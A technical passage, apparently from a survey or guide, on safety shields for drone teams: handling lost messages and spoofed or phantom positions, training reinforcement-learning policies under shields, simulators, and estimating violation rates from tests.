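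They chose a broadcast interval that fits five messages into the 4 seconds, because the chance that at least one of five arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. Five messages span four intervals, so with a delay of 0.5 seconds the interval can be at most (4 − 0.5)/4 = 0.875 seconds. The paper's formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it, which gives a limit of 1.125 seconds, but the drones broadcast every 0.5 seconds, which is within both limits. The calculation leaves no time for braking if only the fifth message arrives.

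To test the system, Phillips and colleagues ordered all the drones to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, an average of 3.2 seconds in advance. Even if the 140 cases were independent, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. The commands came from a ground station, not a learned policy.

### When contact breaks off

In that system, a drone checks for collisions only when a message arrives, so a silent neighbour triggers no response, just as a distant one would. A shield should run a timer for each neighbour and start a fallback as soon as the number of lost messages exceeds K.

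Braking and hovering is a suitable first response because it also works when only one drone loses contact. Suppose drone A stops receiving messages from drone B and brakes. If B still receives A's messages, B's shield can avoid A. If B has lost contact too, it brakes as well. As with a failure of the central computer, the game must let the environment cut contact at any time, so that both drones always have room to stop.

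This precaution requires more space in normal flight. In the earlier example of two drones flying one behind the other at 5 m/s, the follower needed a gap of 2.5 m plus the minimum separation, assuming the leader never braked harder than 4 m/s². If the follower's information can be 0.6 seconds old, the leader may already have been braking for that long, so the gap has to be 5.5 m plus the minimum separation.

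Each drone must also be able to reach its landing place without messages from the others. Phillips and colleagues had their drones hover until the ground station sent an all-clear over a second, long-range radio. A team with only one radio link could not rely on such a signal. In *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, Schildbach (2025) removes the need for messages by giving every robot a contingency trajectory, but demonstrates the method only in two numerical examples.

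In the simulations in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), the safety filter chose the move that least violated its constraints when no safe move was left. Drones overlapped slightly in 5 of 21,088 runs. Four of these runs had traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, and the fifth had unusually high noise.

### False positions

A false position can come from a drone's own sensors, from a neighbour or from a vehicle that does not exist:

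| Fault | What is false | Possible result | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed satellite signal | The drone's estimate of its own position, and every position it broadcasts | It crosses a fence or misleads its neighbours | Compare the satellite position with other on-board sensors |
| Lying or faulty neighbour | The reported position of a real drone | Others leave room in the wrong place | Measure the neighbour's distance and direction |
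| Phantom vehicle | The existence of the drone | Others brake or take detours for nothing | Look for a body at the reported position |

Digital signatures can keep outsiders from joining the network under invented names. They do not help against a compromised team member that sends false data under its own name, as Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*. They also do not help when a spoofed satellite signal gives a drone the wrong position and the drone sends that position with a valid signature.

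*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) shows in simulation that false satellite positions can cause collisions under two swarm control algorithms. There is much less evidence on defences for drone teams. No one seems to have published a test of an automaton shield in a drone team with false positions, so designers have to draw on safety filters for single drones and on work on other team tasks.

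The simplest check is whether a reported movement is physically possible. If a neighbour can fly at up to 10 m/s and each reported position may be wrong by up to 1.5 m, two reports 0.1 seconds apart can differ by at most 4 m. A larger jump means at least one report is false. An error that grows slowly can pass this check, so the drone also needs independent measurements.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) combines such measurements without deciding in advance which sensor to trust. The designer assumes a maximum number of false sensors. The filter leaves out that many sensors in every possible way and checks whether the recent readings from each remaining combination fit the drone's motion model. With eight sensor readings, there are 8 combinations to check if one may be false and 28 if two may be. Each combination that fits gives a possible state, surrounded by a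 margin for noise. The filter then considers only commands that are safe in all the possible states and picks the one closest to the original command. The delay-resilient shield uses the same principle.

Tan and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real drone with a geofence. The proof of safety assumes that a suitable command always exists, which is hard to verify. When no suitable command existed, the filter commanded the drone to stop, which may require trustworthy velocity readings. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to nonlinear systems in general.

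If a drone's radio and camera give different positions for a neighbour, the drone's shield can allow only actions that are safe for both positions.

Mahesh and colleagues studied phantom teammates in simulated teams that explore buildings. When a drone's camera has a clear view of a teammate's claimed position, the drone checks whether the teammate is there. It rejects the identity once it is more than 99% certain that such checks fail more than half the time. Under their statistical model, six failed checks in a row are enough. Each check has a 90% chance of detecting a drone that is present, so a real teammate would fail six in a row only about once in a million times.

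The strongest defences also ignore maps and claims from any identity that the team has not physically confirmed. This restored exploration to normal levels, and honest drones wrongly rejected another honest drone only twice in 2,350 missions. A phantom that claimed to be right beside a real drone could pass the camera check until Mahesh and colleagues added a rule that each physical drone can match only one identity.

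Ignoring unconfirmed neighbours in collision avoidance would be dangerous, because one may be real but hidden behind a wall. The shield should stay clear of the reported position until the drone's own sensors show that it is empty. It should also avoid any body the sensors detect, even one that has sent no message. Until a neighbour has passed the checks, the shield should not rely on its announced plans or assume that it will give way. A phantom neighbour can still cause detours, but it cannot cause the shield to steer the drone into occupied space.

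*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a controller that keeps the drones' network connected enough for them to agree on a common reference value even when some of them spread false information. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) uses monitors to detect compromised robots. Neither agreement nor detection alone keeps two drones apart, but the shield can stop treating a robot as a teammate once a fault is detected.

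The shield can then treat this robot as an adversary, as it would a teammate that has broken its promise. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) takes a similar approach for drones evading pursuers, using a safety condition that must hold for every disturbance within a set limit.

A drone needs to keep much more distance from an adversary than from a teammate. Two cooperative drones approaching head-on at 5 m/s each and braking at 4 m/s² need 6.25 m in total to stop. If one of them keeps going, the other has to move aside, because braking alone won't prevent a collision. Moving 2 m sideways at 4 m/s² takes 1 second, during which the drones get 10 m closer. If the adversary can also follow every turn, a drone in a small fenced area may have no escape. In that case, no shield exists unless the designer assumes tighter limits on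 the adversary's speed or acceleration.

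## Training several robots under a shield

Using a shield during training keeps the robots safe but changes the experience they learn from. When the shield intervenes, the robot carries out a different action from the one its policy proposed, and the designer has to decide which action the learning algorithm should use in its update. In a team, the shield may override one robot's action only because of what another robot proposed.

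### One intervention under four update rules

Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, estimates the return after taking each action a in each state s and stores the estimate as Q(s, a). When taking a in s gives reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over all actions a′.

Suppose a drone's values are 10 for "left" and 6 for "stay". The policy proposes "left" and the shield replaces it with "stay". The drone remains in the same state and receives a reward of −1 for the lost time. With γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. With a learning rate of 0.5, each updated value moves halfway to its target. In the last row of the table, a penalty of −10 replaces the reward for "left", so the target for "left" is −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1.

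| Update rule | New value of "left" | New value of "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action only | 10 | 7 |
| Proposed action only | 9 | 6 |
| Both actions | 9 | 7 |
| Both actions, with a penalty for the proposed one | 4.5 | 7 |

If the algorithm updates only the executed action, the value of "left" stays at 10 wherever the shield always blocks it, and the policy keeps proposing "left". That value also inflates the target for "stay", although the drone can never collect it. With a pre-posed shield, the designer can avoid this error by taking the maximum over the allowed actions only. If "stay" is the best of these, its target falls from 8 to 4.4.

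Updating the value of the proposed action treats the shield as part of the environment, where choosing "left" leaves the robot in place. The value of "left" then falls with each intervention until another action has a higher value. The trained policy may still propose blocked actions, but this is harmless while the shield is on. With the penalty, the value of "left" drops below that of "stay" after a single update, so the policy stops proposing "left" almost at once.

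Alshiekh and colleagues describe the two rules that update both actions. If the policy ranks several actions, the algorithm can update every unsafe action that the shield passed over, so a ranking of three allows up to four updates per step. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path, while the others found worse ones. This is a single small test, but it shows that a penalty can reduce performance.

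Their convergence argument covers all of these shields. The shield and the environment together form a new Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary ones also converges here. This requires two conditions:

- The policy must observe the shield's state as well as the robot's, unless the robot's state determines it. A drone that may spend two steps in a restricted zone needs to know how many it has used.
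- The shield must choose its replacements by a rule that stays the same throughout training.

### Penalties on a real quadrotor

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tests a penalty proportional to the size of each correction the safety filter makes to a command. The filter plans a few steps ahead rather than solving a game. Training episodes also start in safe states. A Crazyflie flew a figure of eight in five trials per policy. The table includes two versions of standard training for comparison.

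| Training | Return | Violations during training | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, weaker version | 263.5 | 47.7% | 237 |
| Standard, stronger version | 311.7 | 14.3% | 144 |
| With filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 11.9% | 235 |
| With filter, penalty weight 1 | 316.1 | 6.3% | 200 |
| With filter, penalty weight 10 | 305.5 | 2.7% | 154 |

A heavier penalty made the commands smoother and violations rarer, but the heaviest one reduced the return by about 3%. The filter lengthened each training step by about 2 milliseconds, or 14%. The violation rates varied widely between trials and none was zero, so this filter did not guarantee safety as a shield with a sound model would. The study used one drone, so it did not test how penalties affect a team.

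### Adding the shield before or after training

A designer can also train a policy without a shield and add one later. In their study of hybrid systems, Brorholt and colleagues call this post-shielding, and training with the shield in place pre-shielding. These terms describe when the shield is introduced, whereas "post-posed" and "pre-posed" describe whether the shield acts after or before the policy chooses an action.

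In their cruise-control task, a car must follow another as closely as possible. The policy trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for a policy that received the shield only after training and had its blocked actions replaced at random. The second policy had learned to rely on actions that the shield later blocked, so its remaining actions worked poorly together. The simulated quadrotor of Kochdumper and colleagues also flew more smoothly when trained with its shield.

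Choosing the replacements more carefully recovered little of the loss:

| How the added shield picks a replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| To minimize interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| To minimize cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| By the policy's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

The cheapest option needed the most interventions, so a low intervention count does not by itself mean that the policy performs well.

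### Removing the shield after training

A policy that trains under a shield may never learn to avoid danger on its own. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this with a two-player version of the video game Snake. They also tried "informed" shields, which give the learner a reward of −100 for every blocked action in each state it visits, including actions the policy did not propose. The thresholds in the table are the highest risk the shield allowed during training. After training, each policy played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

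| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Ordinary shield, threshold 0.01 | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 925 | 741 |

Differences between the policies could be due to chance when the shield was on, but the policy trained without a shield did best when it was off. The penalties reduced the policies' dependence on the shield but did not remove it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed shield penalizes actions several moves before a possible collision, which makes it harder for the learner to connect the penalty with the danger.

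Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, got a better result by removing the shield gradually. They used six grid tasks in which the robot could not observe the full state. After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, they either switched the shield off or applied it with a probability that fell slowly to zero. The average numbers of violations were:

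| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Here even switching the shield off suddenly led to fewer violations than training without one, the opposite of the Snake result. One likely reason is that these learners kept training after losing the shield, while the Snake policies did not. The shield also gave them a better start. In one task, a robot acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one.

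Gradually removing the shield is useful when a rule is only a preference or the shield is much too cautious. This should be done in a simulator, because it lets the robot actually break the rule. For a drone's hard safety rules, five remaining violations are a good reason to keep the shield on.

### When another robot causes the intervention

Suppose blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4 of the six-cell corridor from the earlier examples. Blue stays and orange proposes "left". If a centralized shield stops orange, only orange receives a penalty under the rule of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, although "left" was unsafe only because blue stayed.

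Suppose blue moves out of the way 80% of the time and orange loses 10 points each time the shield intervenes. Proposing "left" then carries an average penalty of 2 points. If moving left is worth only 1.5 points more than waiting, orange learns to wait, even though the way is usually free. A lone robot with a complete view of its state could learn exactly where the shield blocks "left" and propose "stay" only there, but orange can't because blue chooses its move at the same time.

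The designer could instead penalize every robot that could have made the joint action safe by changing only its own action. In this case, blue could have moved left and orange could have stayed, so both would receive a penalty. This would divide the blame more fairly, but it would also penalize blue for choosing to stay, which was reasonable.

The shield also makes a second problem worse. For a robot that learns alone, its teammates are part of the environment, which therefore changes as they learn. Under a centralized shield, their learning also changes which of the robot's own actions take effect. At first, blue acts at random, and orange's "left" is unsafe in two of three cases, when blue stays and when it moves right. The shield never blocks this move if blue later learns to go left every time, and always blocks it if blue learns to stay in cell 3, so orange's earlier experience is misleading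 in either case.

This breaks the condition that the shield's replacements follow a fixed rule. The convergence argument still holds for one learner that controls the whole team, but not for robots that learn separately. Decentralized shields remove this part of the problem, because whether they allow an action depends only on the action and the shield state. The teammates' policies still change, however.

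Priority rules can create a different kind of dependence. Suppose the shield always overrides orange first. When blue tries to enter orange's cell, the shield makes orange back away, so blue learns that flying straight ahead always works. If blue later meets a drone that has equal priority or no room to retreat, its policy may keep proposing the same move, and blue gets stuck because the shield blocks that move each time to prevent a collision.

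These three problems follow from how the shields and learning algorithms work, but no published experiment seems to have isolated them. Melcer and colleagues measured returns with centralized and decentralized shields, but those results are not enough to isolate the problems' effects. An experiment could train the same team with different ways of assigning the penalty, then swap the robots' priorities and measure the returns.

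### Training the robots in order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid changing teammates by training one robot at a time. Their method, cascading learning, uses a graph of dependencies. Robot i depends on robot j if j's choices can change how likely i is to make certain observations. The method works as follows:

1. Pick a robot that depends on no untrained robot.
2. Train its policy under its shield, while the untrained robots act at random.
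3. Fix the finished policy and remove the robot from the graph.
4. Repeat until every robot has a policy.

Each car in the platoon observes only itself and the car in front. The car directly behind the uncontrolled leader trains first, and training continues towards the back. The shields make this order possible. Without them, a car could be hit from behind, so it would also depend on the car behind it, and the method could not start because the dependencies would be circular.

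Each policy receives exactly the same distribution of observations in training as in the finished team, because the robots it depends on already have their final policies and the others cannot affect what it observes. However, each robot minimizes only its own cost, which may not be best for the team. If a designer retrains a car near the front, the policies of the cars behind it no longer receive the distribution they were trained on and may also need retraining.

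Brorholt and colleagues tested the method on ten cars, nine of them controlled. The cost is the sum of the gaps between cars over 100 seconds:

| Training | Shield | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Yes | 71,871 |
| One learner for all cars | Yes | Slightly below random |
| Cascading learning | Yes | As low as 26,435 |
| MAPPO, best run | No | 16,854 |

Cascading learning reduced the average gap from about 80 metres to 29, assuming each of the nine cars adds its gap to the total once a second. The single learner had to choose among 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions and did not improve with more training.

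MAPPO is a widely used method that trains separate policies using a value estimate for the whole team. Its best run had a 36% lower cost than cascading learning because the cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. Many other runs ended training with costs above 100,000, mainly because of a penalty of 1,600 for each unsafe step. Brorholt and colleagues had chosen this penalty by doubling it until safety began to worsen.

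The comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from the training order, because MAPPO had no shield and used a different learning algorithm. Brorholt and colleagues did not report results for a shielded MAPPO team. The order probably matters, since the single learner had the same shields and total number of episodes as cascading learning but barely beat random actions. In the chemical plant, cascading learning again did best, with a cost of 172, against 292 for the single learner and 291 for the best MAPPO result.

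For drones, the method suits a one-way corridor in which each drone reacts only to the one ahead. When two drones can see and avoid each other in open airspace, each depends on the other, so neither can train first.

### Choosing a contract by its return

Adalat and colleagues let all the robots train at once and choose among certified contracts while they learn. A program treats the contracts like slot machines with unknown payouts. It uses one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, records the average return, and tries every contract once before it starts to compare them. For each contract C, it then calculates

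μ_C + β √(log(1 + N) / N_C)

Here μ_C is the contract's average score, N_C is the number of blocks that used it, and N is the total number of blocks for all contracts, with a minimum of 1. The program picks the contract with the highest result. β sets how strongly the second term favours contracts with little recent data. If contract A has averaged 5 over nine blocks and contract B scored 4.6 in one block, then with β = 1 the results are 5.52 for A and 6.15 for B, so B gets another trial.

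After every block, the program multiplies all old counts and total scores by 0.95, so the weight of a block halves after about 14 more blocks. The program can therefore retry a contract that did badly when the policies were untrained. The robots stay safe throughout, because every contract in the list has a certificate and the program switches contracts only between episodes.

A stricter shield can raise the return that robots learn to achieve, even though it only removes options and so can't raise the highest possible return. Suppose two drones each choose a high or a low altitude layer. All four combinations are safe, and the drones earn 1 point if they choose different layers and nothing if they choose the same one. While one drone chooses at random, the other earns 0.5 points on average with either layer, so it has no reason to prefer one. A contract that assigns each drone its own layer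 removes three of the four joint actions, so the team earns 1 point from the first step.

Adalat and colleagues prove that the best policy across all the contracts in the list is also the best safe policy overall, provided that at least one contract allows the best safe policy. They do not prove that the program will find this contract or that the robots will learn the policy.

The higher rewards of the contract teams are weak evidence for the selection method. Each setting had only three training runs, and the contract teams were not compared with a team that kept one contract throughout. In Pressure Plate, only one contract passed certification, so there was no selection to make. The warehouse task had no contract stricter than the team's rule, and the other tasks had only one or two. The gains may come mostly from the contracts' promises.

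Selecting contracts added no noticeable training time, not counting the time needed to build the list. Trying poor contracts can still waste training episodes. In the foraging task, Adalat and colleagues set β to zero because some safe contracts yielded very little reward.

### Choices for a drone team

The best-supported choice is to use the same shield in training and in flight. If the learning algorithm accepts a list of allowed actions, a pre-posed shield removes the need to choose which action to update. With a post-posed shield, the software should record both the proposed and the executed action. Updating both without a penalty is a sensible starting point. If the shield's interventions make the flight jerky, the designer can test a few small penalties.

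Decentralized or contract shields give each robot a more predictable set of actions than a centralized shield does. Cascading learning is worth trying wherever the dependencies have an order. If the shield uses priorities, each robot should train in different roles, so that none always has right of way. This last recommendation is based on the argument about priorities, not on a test.

The intervention rate should usually fall during training, but it is useful only alongside the return and a separate count for each robot:

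| Sign | Likely cause | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention rate does not fall | The algorithm never updates the proposed actions, or the policy cannot observe the shield's state | Update the proposed actions and add the shield's counters to the observations |
| The intervention rate and the return both fall | The penalty makes the policy too timid | Reduce the penalty and see whether the robot still waits when its way is free |
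| One robot receives almost all the interventions | The priority rule always overrides the same robot | Swap the robots' roles and compare the returns |
| Interventions rise again after a long decline | A teammate's policy has changed | Freeze the teammates' policies for a while and see whether the rate settles |
| The return collapses with a new teammate | The policy relies on its old teammate to give way | Train with several teammates and priority orders |
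| The return jumps up or down between blocks of episodes | The program has switched contracts | Plot the return separately for each contract |

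## Testing a shielded drone or team in simulation

The proof that a shield is safe applies to its finite model. A more detailed simulator can show where that model differs from a flying drone. It can also measure what the proof doesn't cover, such as how well the team does its job with the shield on.

### What grid worlds leave out

Researchers have mostly tested multi-robot shields on grid maps or small benchmark suites. Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants on six benchmarks, none with more than three controlled robots. In a grid world, the robots usually move exactly as they do in the shield's model, so a run without collisions helps to check the software but not whether the braking distance is right.

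Grid worlds are still a good first test because they run fast and errors are easy to trace. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents two tools for this stage. MiniGridSafe provides grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents, and generates the shield's model automatically. TempestPy computes a probabilistic shield from a model, a safety rule and a risk threshold, then attaches it to any environment that uses Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulators.

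In one test, a robot had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Shielded learners with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

To attach such a shield to a drone simulator, the designer must write the model by hand, plus a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states. TempestPy stores every state separately, so it only suits small models. Support for multi-robot environments is planned but not yet available.

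### Simulators for quadrotors

Several open-source simulators model quadrotors in more detail. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) simulates a single quadrotor with limits on its state and commands. *Learning to Fly* (Panerati, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced gym-pybullet-drones, which simulates several drones and the air flow between them. *QuadSwarm* (Huang, Batra and colleagues, 2023) is a fast simulator for training large teams, and *OmniDrones* runs thousands of simulations at once on a graphics card.

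Two simulators add more realism. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (Tayal, 2026) follows the approach of gym-pybullet-drones and adds wind and delays. *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) runs fast and uses a model fitted to measurements of real drones.

| Simulator | Vehicles | Air effects | Most useful for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym | One, moving in one or two dimensions | Wind-like forces | Fences and speed limits |
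| gym-pybullet-drones | Several, with speed tests up to 80 | Drag, ground effect, downwash | Small teams that fly close together |
| QuadSwarm | Up to 128 in published training | Simplified downwash | Collision avoidance in large teams |
| OmniDrones | One or several | Random wind and drag, downwash | Training in varied conditions |
| MuJoCo-Drones-Gym | Any number | Steady wind, gusts, turbulence, drag, ground effect, downwash | Wind and delays |
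| Crazyflow | Thousands | Measured drag, plus any disturbance the user adds | Very large numbers of runs |

The graphics-card version of MuJoCo-Drones-Gym leaves out the aerodynamic effects, so a tester who needs downwash must use the slower version.

Safe-control-gym checks its limits separately at each step. A rule such as "leave the zone within two steps" depends on several steps, so the tester has to run a safety automaton alongside the simulator. The automaton should be a separate program from the shield and should read the drone's true position. If the two shared a faulty fence map, the drone could enter a forbidden zone without either program recording it.

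The published feature lists of these simulators don't mention lost messages between drones. A tester can simulate communication faults with a small program that delays, drops or falsifies neighbours' positions before the policy and the shield receive them. MuJoCo-Drones-Gym already delays sensor readings by up to 20 milliseconds and commands by up to 50, but it applies these delays to each drone's own data.

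### How far to trust the simulator

The simulator's physics also needs checking. Gym-pybullet-drones and MuJoCo-Drones-Gym use the same downwash formula. With the coefficients that Tayal lists, the downwash from one Crazyflie pushes down on another 1 metre directly below it with a force of about 29% of the lower drone's weight. At less than about 48 centimetres, this force exceeds the lower drone's spare thrust, so it can't hold its height. A separation rule for such drones therefore needs a larger vertical distance than a horizontal one.

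But the same formula makes the simulated downwash disappear when the drones are about 69 centimetres apart in height, unless one is exactly above the other. The width of the air column depends on 0.16z − 0.11, where z is the height difference in metres, and this is zero at that spacing. Real downwash would not have such a gap, so a test at only that spacing would miss the danger.

Schuck and colleagues compared simulated flights with real flights of a Crazyflie on four trajectories. The typical position error was 11 to 60 millimetres in Crazyflow and 19 to 122 in gym-pybullet-drones. For a 2.2-kilogram drone, Crazyflow's simpler model had errors of 53 to 160 millimetres. A fence margin must be larger than these averages. The figures come from single drones, so they don't show how accurately the simulators reproduce interactions within a team.

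### Check the finite model first

Before training a policy, the tester should compare the shield's model with the simulator:

1. Place the drone at many points in every cell, including the edges and corners.
2. Apply each action for one decision period.
3. Check that the drone ends in a cell that the model lists as a possible successor.
4. Check that it broke no rule on the way there.

The earlier one-axis grid had 2,400 cells and three actions, so running 100 trials for each combination takes 720,000 trials, each covering half a second of simulated flight. At the 730,000 steps a second that *OmniDrones* reached with one drone in each of 4,096 parallel simulations, this would take about half a minute. Testing every pair of cells for two drones with the same coverage would take more than two days. Since distant drones don't affect each other's motion, the tester can check each drone alone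 and then test pairs only where downwash matters.

The trials should also vary the vehicle's properties. Tayal recommends varying the mass by up to 20% and the thrust by up to 15%, and considers motor lag and command delay the largest effects that models of small quadrotors usually omit. A drone flying at 5 m/s travels 25 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay, which is half the length of a cell in that grid.

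For the real vehicle, designers can set the disturbance limits from flight measurements, which Kochdumper and colleagues call conformance checking. If any trial ends in a cell that the model excludes, designers must add the missing transition and recompute the shield.

### What to measure

Once the model passes, the tester can run the shielded policy and record several measures together, because each can be misleading on its own:

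| Measure | How to record it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Episodes that reach an error state, counted separately in training and in use | Near misses, so also record the smallest distance |
| Intervention rate | Share of decisions that the shield changes, for each drone | One drone that always has to give way |
| Task return | Reward without any penalties for interventions, and the share of runs that succeed | A few runs in which the team gets stuck |
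| Permissiveness | Share of joint actions that the shield allows | Heavy restrictions when drones are close together |
| Synthesis time | All the computation before flight, including any centralized shield that is later split | Slow responses during flight, so also record the longest one |
| Memory | Peak use during synthesis, and the size of the finished shield on each drone | A small finished shield that needed a huge computer to build |

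The tester must define a violation before the test. *SkySim* (2026) recorded the smallest distance between drones in simulated formations of 10 and 30. The drones came closer than 0.8 metres, the distance at which the avoidance system starts to act, but stayed beyond the collision distance of about 55 millimetres. Whether these runs count as safe depends on which distance the rule uses.

Permissiveness also has more than one definition. Heck and colleagues judge a shield's permissiveness by which policies it leaves completely unchanged. A tester can approximate this by running several safe policies and counting how often the shield interferes with them. Another measure, the number of allowed actions, is easier to calculate but gives equal weight to actions that no sensible policy would choose.

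The tester should repeat every measurement with two, three, four and more drones. Adding drones to the same space also makes it more crowded, so the tester should run a second series in which the space grows with the team. The first series measures the effect of crowding, and the second the effect of team size alone. If each extra drone multiplies the synthesis time by a similar factor, synthesis may take too long with even one more drone.

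The comparison needs at least two baselines. The first is the same learning algorithm without a shield. If the unshielded policy never breaks the rule either, the scenario is too easy to test the shield. This happened on one of the grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used.

The second baseline is a hand-written rule. For a fence, the drone could brake whenever coasting for one more period would leave it too little room to stop. For a team, each drone could have a number and brake whenever a lower-numbered drone comes within a fixed distance. If such a rule prevents as many violations as the shield and the drone or team earns as much reward, the shield may not be worth its computation. All versions should face the same starting positions and gusts, so that none gets easier conditions by chance.

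### What zero violations show

Suppose each run has the same probability p of a violation and the runs are independent. The probability of no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. Higher rates would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time.

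| Runs without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a simulated quadrotor stayed safe in every sampled episode, keeping below a ceiling and within two side limits. Without the mathematical argument for safety, the strength of such a result depends on the number of episodes. After a hundred safe episodes, the true failure rate could still be 3%.

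Measuring very low failure rates requires a fast simulator. Three million ten-minute flights last 57 years in total. Gym-pybullet-drones simulates one drone at about 17 times real time on a laptop, so a single copy would need more than three years. Crazyflow, at its peak speed of 900 million steps a second, could simulate the same flights in about 17 minutes, using 500 steps per simulated second. Running the policy and the shield would add to this time.

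The 3/n rule doesn't apply to training episodes. The policy changes as it learns from them, so they are neither independent nor equally risky. Suppose a team completes 20,000 training episodes without a violation, but its policy finds a risky shortcut only in the last 200. Applying the rule to all 20,000 episodes would give a bound of 0.015%, but the earlier episodes contain no evidence about the shortcut. Even if the policy had stayed fixed for the last 200 episodes, the bound from those episodes would be 1.5%.

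The tester should freeze the policy and run new episodes with independently chosen starting positions and disturbances. An episode with eight drones counts as one test because the drones share the same conditions. The tester also learns little about how the next training run will turn out by repeatedly testing the same policy. For example, ten training runs with ten test episodes each give 100 episodes but only ten policies. Even if all ten policies are safe, up to 26% of training runs could still produce an unsafe policy.

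If one violation occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. After fixing the cause, the tester must start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

Besides doing random runs, testers should also search deliberately for failures, using policies that fly towards the fence and gusts that push the drone the same way. This search finds errors faster, but its failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in normal flight. The 3/n bound from the random runs covers only the conditions they sampled.

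### Finding the cause of a violation

A violation under an automaton shield means that one of the proof's assumptions failed or that the rule or the software contains an error. Finding out which requires a log of the drone's true state, the observation, the shield's state, the allowed actions and the executed action at every step.

| Check in the log | If the check fails | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
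| Was the first state in the winning region? | Unsafe start | The simulator placed two drones too close together |
| Did the observed cell match the true cell? | Wrong observation | Sensor noise, an old message or an error in the translation function |
| Was the executed action on the allowed list? | Software error | The program numbered the actions differently or bypassed the shield |
| Did the model list the cell the drone reached? | Missing transition | A gust, delay or load that the model leaves out |

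The tester should look for the earliest failed check, which may come many steps before the violation. Once a drone is in a lost state, as in the example with the line of cells, the error occurred in the step that brought it there or earlier, not in the last command.

If every check passes, the error is probably in the synthesis program, the automaton or the labels on the cells. The drone may also have broken the rule between two decisions. To find errors in the synthesis program, the tester can solve a very small game by hand and compare the solution with the program's.

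A probabilistic shield permits some violations, so testers have to count them to detect an error. If the shield correctly limits the total risk to 1% per run, 1,000 runs should contain at most ten violations on average. Twenty or more would occur by chance in only about 0.3% of such tests. The log should also record when the shield falls back on the least dangerous action, because a violation can then occur even if the software works as designed.

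The simulator may be wrong. Schuck and colleagues found that a Crazyflie simulated in CrazySim crashed every time it attempted a fast circle that a real Crazyflie completed. CrazySim left out a torque that occurs when the rotors change speed, and its flight software and physics ran on different clocks. A typing error had also made one aerodynamic term ten times too large for one propeller.

They corrected four differences, then removed the corrections one at a time. On the fast circle, the error was 125 millimetres with all four corrections and 251 millimetres without the clock correction. Without the correction for the missing torque, the simulated drone could not complete the test. A tester can investigate a shield violation in the same way, by replaying the run with the same random numbers and switching off wind, sensor noise and delays one at a time. If the violation disappears only when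 the delays are off, the shield's model probably allows too little time for the drone to respond.
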